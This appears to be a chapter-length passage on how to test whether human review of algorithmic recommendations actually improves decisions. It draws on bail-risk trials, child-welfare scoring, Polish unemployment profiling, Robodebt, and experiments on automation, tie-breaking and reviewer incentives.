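The Dane County bail trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), dealt with unseen outcomes by withholding advice at random. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person on a signature or demand cash bail. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff printed the assessment for the judge only if the last digit was even. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes the lawyers also described the person's job, family or criminal history.

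The following table is calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report for the 1,891 cases in the interim data.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge demanded cash when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge demanded cash when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Judge demanded cash, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

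Showing the judge the recommendations raised agreement with them by only 5.6 percentage points. The judge's decisions agreed with the recommendations 70% of the time in cases where the judge didn't see the score, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report this as the rate for judges who saw it. The overall share of cases with cash bail hardly changed because the score made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others. An evaluator who looked only at that share would have concluded that the judge ignored the tool.

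To tell whether decisions improved, the researchers needed to compare the number of mistakes in the two groups. These are the counts for new crimes in Imai and colleagues' version of the data.

| | Score withheld (943 people) | Score shown (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released on a signature, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
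| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Nobody knows, for either group, how many of the people in the bottom row would have stayed out of trouble on a signature. Some paid the bail and went home, but their behaviour under bail doesn't show how they would have behaved without it. However, because the groups were random, the total share who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature should be about the same in both. The share who were released on a signature and stayed out of trouble was 0.7 points higher when the judge saw the score, so the share who faced unnecessary cash bail must have been about 0.7 points lower.

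The share whom the judge released and who committed a new crime was also 1.1 points lower, so total wrong decisions fell by just under two points. This drop could easily be chance, since a simple comparison of these counts has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for details of each case, which should make the estimate more precise. They found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

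Researchers can do the calculation without knowing everything the judge knew, which Ben-Michael and colleagues consider an important advantage. But researchers must assume that the score affects arrested people only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if, for example, a defence lawyer told a client about a high score and the client behaved more carefully as a result.

Researchers could also compare the judge with the tool because they could see most of the relevant outcomes. When the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, they could see what happened next. When both chose cash bail, any mistake was shared, so it didn't affect the comparison. The only relevant outcomes they couldn't see were for people the tool would have released but the judge did not, about 8% of cases. By considering the best and worst possible outcomes for these people, the researchers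 could calculate a fairly narrow range for the difference between the judge and the tool.

The researchers used this method to establish that relying on the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. For missed court dates, the results favour the judge if requiring cash bail unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who doesn't return. For violent crime, they favour the judge if it is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Below these weights the results are ambiguous, and they did not favour the tool at any weight tested.

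Researchers can use the same records to test programs that no court has adopted. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to decide each case. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. More recent models might do better, and a court with similar records could check this without letting them decide any cases.

### The final results

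The interim analysis covered about 40% of the trial's cases and "one judge's track record", according to the headline on Harvard's account of the work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The researchers reported the final results to the county in January 2024. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the score changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, signature releases fell from 58% to 45% when the score was available. But 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The score also had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

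Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have been poor at identifying risky people, since those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. But that comparison includes only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If the judicial officers kept the riskiest high scorers in jail throughout, the tool would look weaker than it is.

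The other explanation is that bail rarely changed what people did. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they faced low cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented little crime, though they might still have spared people unnecessary bail. An organisation should therefore check whether a decision can affect an outcome before using that outcome to evaluate the people who make the decision.

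Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score, so the trial measured the effect of giving it to both the judge and the lawyers. A judge might have responded differently if the lawyers had not seen it.

The county ended the randomization before these results were available. In a memo to interested parties, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The final report came four years later, partly because the researchers had to follow people for two years. Ending the randomization also left the county without a comparison group for later cases. If it had continued to withhold the score in a random tenth of cases, it could have checked whether new judges or changes to the tool altered the result.

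### The same tool with stricter judges

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses another trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah's judges were much stricter than the tool, whereas the judge in Dane County was usually more lenient. When the tool recommended release, the Utah judges released only 20% of people without seeing the score and 28% after seeing it. They agreed with the tool in 42% of all cases without the score and 48% with it.

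Seeing the score therefore increased agreement by about six points in both Utah and Dane County. But Utah's judges overrode the tool's recommendations about twice as often as the judge in Dane County, usually to require cash bail from people the tool recommended releasing. Whether those overrides were mistakes depends partly on what bail achieves.

Imai and colleagues divide arrested people into four types:

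- those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail
- those who would commit a new crime either way
- those whom bail would prevent from committing one
- those who would commit one only if they faced bail, perhaps because it cost them their job

Cash bail prevents crime only in the third type. An ordinary risk score can't distinguish the second type from the third, because people of both types would commit a crime if released. The researchers propose "triage scores", which would account for the likely outcome of each decision, but they haven't built one for any court.

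Estimating the effect of each decision requires assuming that the researchers' data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the later outcome, which is a stronger assumption than the Dane County analysis required. The assumption is plausible in Utah because judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the police officers' accounts. It would fail if a judge searched online and found something important that is missing from the data.

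On this analysis, whether the score helps depends on how people value each outcome. Seeing the score made judges more lenient, so the case for showing it is stronger if cash bail counts as a serious harm. The researchers leave that judgment to the decision-makers. One county could reasonably conclude from the trial that its judges should see the score, while another that cared less about unnecessary bail might find the same evidence inconclusive.

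### Judges who outperform the algorithm

An average can hide large differences between reviewers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Angelova and others studied 62 judges who could override a bail algorithm. Courts assigned cases to the judges at random, so the researchers could compare their decisions on similar groups of defendants. Most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a minority did better.

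To find out why, the researchers collected details that the algorithm didn't use, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state. These details helped predict the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm, which suggests that these judges used the information consistently. They were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a strong sign that someone would misbehave.

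Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar weakness in the judges they studied, who seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. Among high-risk people, the judges were most likely to release those whose current charge was minor, and they often treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. They released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk.

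An office could use this approach to find out which facts its best caseworkers rely on and teach the others to look for them. Some caseworkers who do best in a single set of results will have been lucky, so the office should identify the best performers from half of the cases and check whether they still do better on the other half. The evidence about what distinguishes the best judges is only suggestive, because it comes from 62 judges, and only a minority of them outperformed the algorithm.

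### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Staff who screen reports of possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports need a closer look. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied their decisions during a period when some of the scores were wrong. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the software miscalculated information about families' past contact with child welfare services. Staff could see the correct information in the county's data systems and take it into account, and they often resisted the wrong scores.

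This is some of the best evidence that review can work outside a laboratory, because the staff were doing their normal jobs and the errors were real. The fault tested staff much as deliberately planted errors would have. Staff also had independent evidence, which Sele and Chugunova's participants lacked.

An office that discovers a similar fault can repeat the analysis if it has kept both the input data and the scores that staff saw. It should recalculate each score and compare how often staff departed from wrong scores and from right ones. If they departed from both equally often, that would suggest that they distrusted the scores in general.

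Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that children were safer. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the software should have produced, but a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction. Outcome data are also incomplete, because if staff decide not to investigate a report, the county may never find out whether the child was at risk.

### Profiles that advisers rarely changed in Poland

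From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. An adviser entered a person's answers to questions, and the program assigned a profile that the adviser could change. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported official figures showing that advisers changed fewer than one profile in 100. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

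This override rate limits how many errors the advisers can have corrected. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, changing 1% of all profiles could have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. If only 0.5% were wrong, the same number of changes could have corrected every error. The log of changes is not enough to tell these cases apart, because it doesn't include an independent judgement of which profile each person should have had.

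Other evidence makes it unlikely that the advisers simply agreed with the program. They had little time, some feared trouble with their supervisors, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The ministry could have tested the effect of these pressures by asking advisers from other job centres to assign profiles to a sample of people without seeing the program's answers. If their profiles differed from the program's in 15% of cases, pressure or deference would explain the low override rate better than agreement.

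The log could also have missed some human influence. An adviser who wanted a different profile could have changed an answer and rerun the program, and the result would have looked like an approval. An office should therefore record changes to the input data as well as to the final decision.

Establishing the right profile for each person would have been harder than measuring disagreement. If a person received no training and stayed unemployed, nobody knows whether training would have helped. A randomized trial could have offered more help to some of the people near the boundary between two profiles, then compared how many in each group found work.

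### Debts without evidence in Australia

In the Robodebt scheme, the organisation had removed most of the human checking. The scheme compared the tax office's record of people's yearly income with what they had reported while claiming benefits. If someone didn't provide payslips or other details, the software could divide the yearly income evenly between fortnights and calculate a debt from that.

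This method is wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The software would therefore calculate that she had failed to report A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, although she had reported correctly.

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Before the scheme, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for the missing details. Once the process was automated, the people who received the letters had to disprove the debts. By 2020 the government had agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

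An auditor could have found the fault by checking a small random sample of debts, without an override rate, a randomised trial or any later outcome. The benefit depended on income in each fortnight, and many files contained no evidence of that income. The sample would have shown how often it was missing. The auditor could then have obtained payslips for the sample to see how many people owed nothing or less than the amount in the letter.

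Appeals also provided a warning. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging alone didn't prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings but continued the practice. The tribunal's reasoning applied to every debt calculated in the same way, so the department didn't need to know what share of people would win an appeal to see the problem.

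### What the records could prove

| System | Most useful records | What they could establish | What they left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Who saw the score at random, decisions, later arrests | Whether showing the score reduced wrong decisions | How many people faced unnecessary bail |
| Allegheny County | Scores that staff saw, correct input data | Whether staff resisted wrong scores | Whether children were safer |
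| Poland | Number of profiles that advisers changed | The most errors that changes could have corrected, for a given error rate | How many profiles were wrong |
| Robodebt | Income data and evidence in each file | Whether each debt had any support | How much each person really owed |

The Dane County trial provides the strongest evidence about cause and effect because it randomized who saw the score, but it took years and found almost nothing to act on. Robodebt did far more harm, and the simplest test would have been enough to find its fault. An office that suspects a fault in the rule should therefore start by reading a random sample of files, and use a trial for questions the files can't answer.

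The Polish ministry needed a blind second review of a few hundred randomly chosen profiles, like the sample suggested for Cigna's refusals. More records of the same kind wouldn't have solved its problem, because they would still have contained no independent judgements.

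## Deciding what to do with the result

Suppose a blind second review confirms that Team A's caseworkers get 885 of 1,000 claims right, against 900 for the algorithm alone. Before it changes anything, the office should check whether chance could explain the shortfall. Team A's overrides corrected 30 errors and introduced 45. The difference of 15 has a margin of error of about 17, so the real effect of review could be from 32 fewer right decisions per thousand to two more. With 4,000 claims and the same rates, the range would narrow to between 6 and 24 fewer per thousand, and the office could be fairly confident that review does harm.

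If the shortfall is real, the remedy depends on the pattern behind it.

| Pattern of results | Choice it favours |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers miss errors that the file would have exposed | Change how they review |
| Full checks catch errors but rushed ones don't | Send people fewer cases |
| Caseworkers decide well alone but choose badly between their answer and the program's | Collect separate judgements and combine them |
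| The algorithm alone beats assisted caseworkers on claims that the office can identify in advance | Automate those claims |
| Caseworkers do better without the recommendations | Withdraw the algorithm |

Some of these overlap. If the office sends people fewer cases and hires nobody, the program in effect decides the rest.

### Changing how people review

Reviewers who miss visible errors may need a hint about where to look. Qazi and colleagues tested such a hint in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. As in the team's earlier trial, each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, this time version 5.1. Every physician received three recommendations with deliberate errors, but only one group got help spotting them.

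That group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a coloured signal for each recommendation. The colour depended on the average of confidence ratings from three language models made by different companies. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

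This is encouraging, since physicians in the earlier trial remained vulnerable to wrong advice after training alone. But the "nudge" included a second opinion from three other models, and the trial can't separate the effect of that opinion from the effect of the accuracy figure. The overall score also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't establish how much the correction rate rose or whether physicians rejected more good advice.

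Other models may detect deliberate errors more easily than natural ones, because they might make the same natural errors themselves. An office could test a signal with little effort by running it on past mistakes and counting how many it flags.

Reviewers may also improve if they learn how their earlier decisions turned out. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment that Walter ran with Biermann and Horton. A simple explanation of a biased program helped more participants notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their detection of the bias and their decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best when the program, the task, the data and the reviewer all stay the same, so an office whose supplier updates the software every month may benefit less.

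### Separate judgements with a tie-breaker

Team A had the right answer to 82 of the 100 claims that the program got wrong, then abandoned 52 of those answers. Asking caseworkers to commit to a judgement first may not be enough to prevent this, because it did not help participants in the heart-sound trial. Berger and colleagues instead propose that a person and the AI decide each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

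With two possible answers, this amounts to a majority vote of two people and a program. If *h* is the accuracy of each person, *a* is the program's, and their mistakes are independent:

- accuracy = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The benefits office would get 938 claims right (*h* = 0.82, *a* = 0.9), 53 more than with Team A's review but seven fewer than with Team B's. A team that already recognises wrong recommendations has little to gain from the method.

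The vote beats the program alone only if both people are right when the program is wrong more often than both are wrong when it is right. In symbols:

- (*h*/(1 − *h*))² > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Caseworkers would need to be more than 75% accurate on their own to improve on a program that is right 90% of the time, and more than 87.5% accurate if the program is right 98% of the time.

Berger and colleagues tried the method on their ten datasets by pairing the answers of people who had worked without advice. It was more accurate than giving people advice in every dataset, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. Compared with 16 versions of advice that included explanations, it did better than 11, about the same as two and worse than three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone judged correctly only 51% of the time. The program was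 87% accurate, so those people would have done better to follow it more often.

The method helps most when the AI is right. Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements, about twice the 34% rate for people given advice. They rejected a wrong AI less often (47% against 80%), but the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

Those percentages also suggest that the figure of 938 may be too high. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, tie-breakers would be right equally often whichever side the AI was on. They were right far less often when the AI was wrong, presumably because the same cases were hard for both. If the office's tie-breakers were right at those rates, the office would get only about 892 claims right, which is still more than with Team A's review but fewer than with the algorithm alone. The office should therefore try the method on reworked claims before adopting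 it. The trial needs only the stored recommendations and two unaided judgements of each claim.

Tie-breaking also takes time. People and the AI disagreed on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the benefits office they would disagree on 244 claims in 1,000, which at 12 minutes each is about 49 hours of extra work, slightly more than its eight caseworkers have in a day. Senior officers would be the best people to break the ties. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the method beat advice by about 6 to 17 points when a high performer broke the tie, but did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when a low performer did.

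### Which decisions to automate

The MIT fact-checking experiment offers direct evidence on dividing cases between people and a program. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025; results here are from the August 2026 version) asked members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

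In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this probability, *x*, for each of 30 statements. The researchers estimated *V*(*x*), the share that people classified correctly after seeing *x*. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The rule for automating a case follows directly:

- automate if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

People were more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, where the AI was no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time. Outside the 33% to 69% range, they would have done better to follow the AI.

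The second stage tested five arrangements on new participants. The table also includes the AI's accuracy on its own, and it gives human time as an average over all statements, including the automated ones.

| Arrangement | Right | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide with it | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide with a three-level version of it | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
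| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Automating the cases where the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 points over showing people the probability for every statement, and it more than halved their work. Once those cases were automated, showing the probability for the rest made no significant difference, because an uncertain prediction gives people little information. When a person had to decide every case, showing the AI's probability raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and a simple three-level version worked as well as the exact figure.

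The right remedy depends on why people make mistakes. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was at 50%, but spending less time made their own information only slightly less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting participants' overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by 0.1. An earlier study of professional radiologists found the reverse pattern, so an office can't assume that its caseworkers resemble either group.

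A benefits office would have to adapt the rule. The experiment counted all mistakes equally, but an office that considers wrongful refusals much worse than wrongful approvals might automate only the confident approvals and have people keep deciding refusals. Calibration is also an average, so a program can be right on 97% of the claims it is confident about and still be confidently wrong about everyone with a common name. The office would therefore need to keep checking a random sample of the automated claims.

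The division of work also changes as programs improve. The researchers combined their estimate of *V* with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. The share of statements worth giving to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people saw Sol's probability and decided every case themselves, they would be right on a predicted 83.0% of statements, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone.

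The remaining human contribution may be too small to measure with this database. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The prediction also assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, which nobody has tested.

### What vigilance costs

Sending people only the doubtful cases also helps with a problem that gets worse as programs improve, which Bastani and Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their argument, checking takes effort, and when errors are rare, people spend nearly all of that effort on output that was already right. The pay needed to keep them checking therefore rises as the AI becomes more reliable.

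Suppose a proper check takes effort that a caseworker values at £2 and catches 60% of wrong recommendations. If she doesn't check, she approves every recommendation. Her manager can't see whether she checks, so the office pays a bonus for each right decision. If a share *p* of recommendations are wrong, checking raises her chance of earning the bonus by 0.6*p*, so the bonus must be at least £2/(0.6*p*) to make checking worth her effort.

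| Wrong recommendations | Smallest bonus per right decision |
|---|---|
| 10% | £33 |
| 2% | £167 |
| 0.1% | £3,333 |

The office would pay this on almost every claim, since nearly all decisions would be right whether or not she checked.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. This remains true if the employer checks only a random sample of decisions or compares each person's answers with a colleague's. The paper proposes planting errors and paying reviewers for each one they correct. If 2% of the caseworker's cases contained planted errors, a bonus of £167 for each one she corrected would be enough however accurate the program became. She would earn it on about 1.2% of cases, so the office would pay an average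 of £2 a case.

The scheme has no penalty for wrongful overrides, because the model assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. A real caseworker with £167 at stake has a reason to override anything that looks odd, so the office would have to deduct something for wrongful overrides. The model also assumes that people weigh only money and effort. A caseworker who cares what happens to claimants might check carefully for much less money, although according to the Wharton article, professional norms alone probably cannot sustain attention when an AI rarely fails.

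Even if planted errors solve the motivation problem, the checks may not be worth their cost. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, £2 checks that catch 60% of errors cost £3,333 for every real error caught. If an office considers a typical error less harmful than that, it would do better to stop routine review and spend the money on random checks and faster appeals.

Bastani and Cachon expect some organisations to accept occasional failures, and others to delay adopting better AI or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps staff alert. The Wharton article recommends a program that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

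### When to withdraw the algorithm

An office should stop showing recommendations if its caseworkers decide better without them and the algorithm alone is no better than the unaided caseworkers. If the recommendations lead to worse decisions on only one type of claim, such as those from the self-employed, the office can hide them for that type and keep the rest. Before hiding any, it should test a few caseworkers without the program, since long use may have weakened their skills and figures from before its introduction may be out of date.

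Green gives reasons for withdrawing an algorithm that don't depend on its accuracy. He argues that some uses, such as police facial recognition, violate people's rights, and that better review would only make them look more acceptable. For other uses, he considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, based on independent testing, transparency and the stakes. He would give an untrustworthy algorithm no part in a decision that requires a lot of discretion. A trustworthy one can make most decisions that require little discretion, and too much human involvement may make those decisions worse. In the mixed cases, he would leave decisions to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

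Adding up a claimant's income requires little discretion, but deciding whether two flatmates live as a couple requires a lot, so different steps of the same benefits claim could deserve different treatment.

### Who should have to prove what

An agency that has bought a program may not want to find out that its human review doesn't work. In February 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Walter proposed that the law require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. The test would establish whether people can judge the quality of the recommendations and overrule them when necessary. In its simplest form, it would compare outcomes under oversight with those that would have resulted without human intervention. The Act's oversight article, as adopted, does not require this comparison.

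Walter proposes two different responses to a failed test. In the policy brief, the Act would limit or prohibit the oversight. In an article for The Parliament Magazine that called for randomised trials, Walter argues that a system should not go into use in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. The first response could leave a program to decide alone, while the second keeps the program out of use. To choose between them, an office would need results for people deciding without the program, which the simplest version of the test doesn't provide.

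Green would require an agency to justify in writing both the algorithm and the planned human review before using the algorithm. Developers would first study laypeople using the system in a laboratory, which is quick and harms nobody, and then study practitioners. The agency could go ahead only if the results suggested that the algorithm would improve people's decisions and that people could perform the oversight expected of them. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the system in use, including whether overrides differ by race.

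The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green bases this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. In Walter's plan, evidence determines whether an agency may rely on human review, while Green's also lets voters' representatives reject a system that passes every test.

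The most obvious objection is the staff time required. In the earlier example, measuring a correction rate to within ten points took 18 caseworkers ten weeks, and a small council may employ only five. Green would limit the requirement to high-stakes uses, and councils with the same software could share test files and results. But he also notes that people's responses depend on how each institution introduces a tool, so each council would still need its own small check. Proving the case first also harms some claimants. In the invented office, unaided caseworkers make 180 mistakes per thousand claims and assisted ones make 115, so every month of preparation leaves some people with wrong decisions that the program would have prevented. A trial in a few branches would reduce that harm while producing the evidence.

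Making such tests realistic is harder. A supplier who tests oversight before selling a system doesn't know how many files each buyer's staff will face, and a laboratory test can't reproduce habits formed over months. Results can shift even between similar tests. When Agarwal and colleagues showed people the AI's probability for every statement, accuracy was 73.5% in the first stage and 72.3% two months later, a drop nearly half as large as the gain from automation. Failing a test before use is still informative, because reviewers who miss most errors with complete files and plenty of time are unlikely to catch them in a busy office. A pass is weaker evidence, and an agency should treat it as permission to run a trial with real cases.

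Programs can also change faster than anyone can test them. GPT-4o was a leading model when the MIT experiment began and was far behind two years later. The researchers' method partly solves this problem, because they could use it to recalculate the best division of work for a new model without recruiting anyone. In their experiment, its predictions came within 1.6 points of the observed accuracy for all five arrangements, but those tests kept the same AI. An agency could use the calculation to decide whether an update needs a full retest, but should run one anyway if staff start to treat the new version differently.

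### What an adequate report contains

A council or regulator can't judge an agency's case for human review from an override rate and a description of the training. The table shows what the benefits office might report about Team A. All the figures are invented, and the figures by group are new.

| Item | Entry for Team A |
|---|---|
| Comparison | On the same 1,000 claims, 900 right for the algorithm alone and 885 after review, a difference of −15 (95% interval −32 to +2). Caseworkers without recommendations: 820 of 1,000 |
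| Error rates | Correction rate 30% (21% to 39%); wrongful override rate 5.0% (3.6% to 6.4%) |
| Capacity | A proper check takes 12 minutes; caseworkers have just under three minutes per claim, enough to check 24% of claims properly |
| Results by group | Wrongful refusals among 200 claims from migrants: 35 for the algorithm alone, 30 after review. Among the other 800 claims: 25 and 10 |
| Next test | 1 June 2027, or earlier after a change to the program, the staff or the caseload |

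Anyone reporting the comparison should explain how the office established the right answers and how it weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful grants. They should also state how many caseworkers the error rates are based on, because the intervals are too narrow if only a few people produced the results.

Reading the entries together can suggest a remedy. Team A corrects only 30% of wrong recommendations, but its caseworkers have a quarter of the time a proper check takes. The office should therefore try sending them fewer claims before concluding that they can't do the job.

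Review corrects a smaller share of wrongful refusals for migrants than for everyone else, which the totals don't show. It prevents 20 wrongful refusals, but only five of them are among migrants, who receive more than half of the algorithm's wrongful refusals. The wrongful refusal rate falls from 17.5% to 15% for migrants and from about 3% to 1% for everyone else. The office should find out whether caseworkers override less readily for migrants or whether migrants' files lack the documents that would show the error.

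Before the next test, the office should also state what result would make it change or end the review. When the supplier releases a new version of the algorithm, the office can run it on the stored claims within a day to update the algorithm's own results. It can then plant new errors over the following weeks to check whether caseworkers still catch them.
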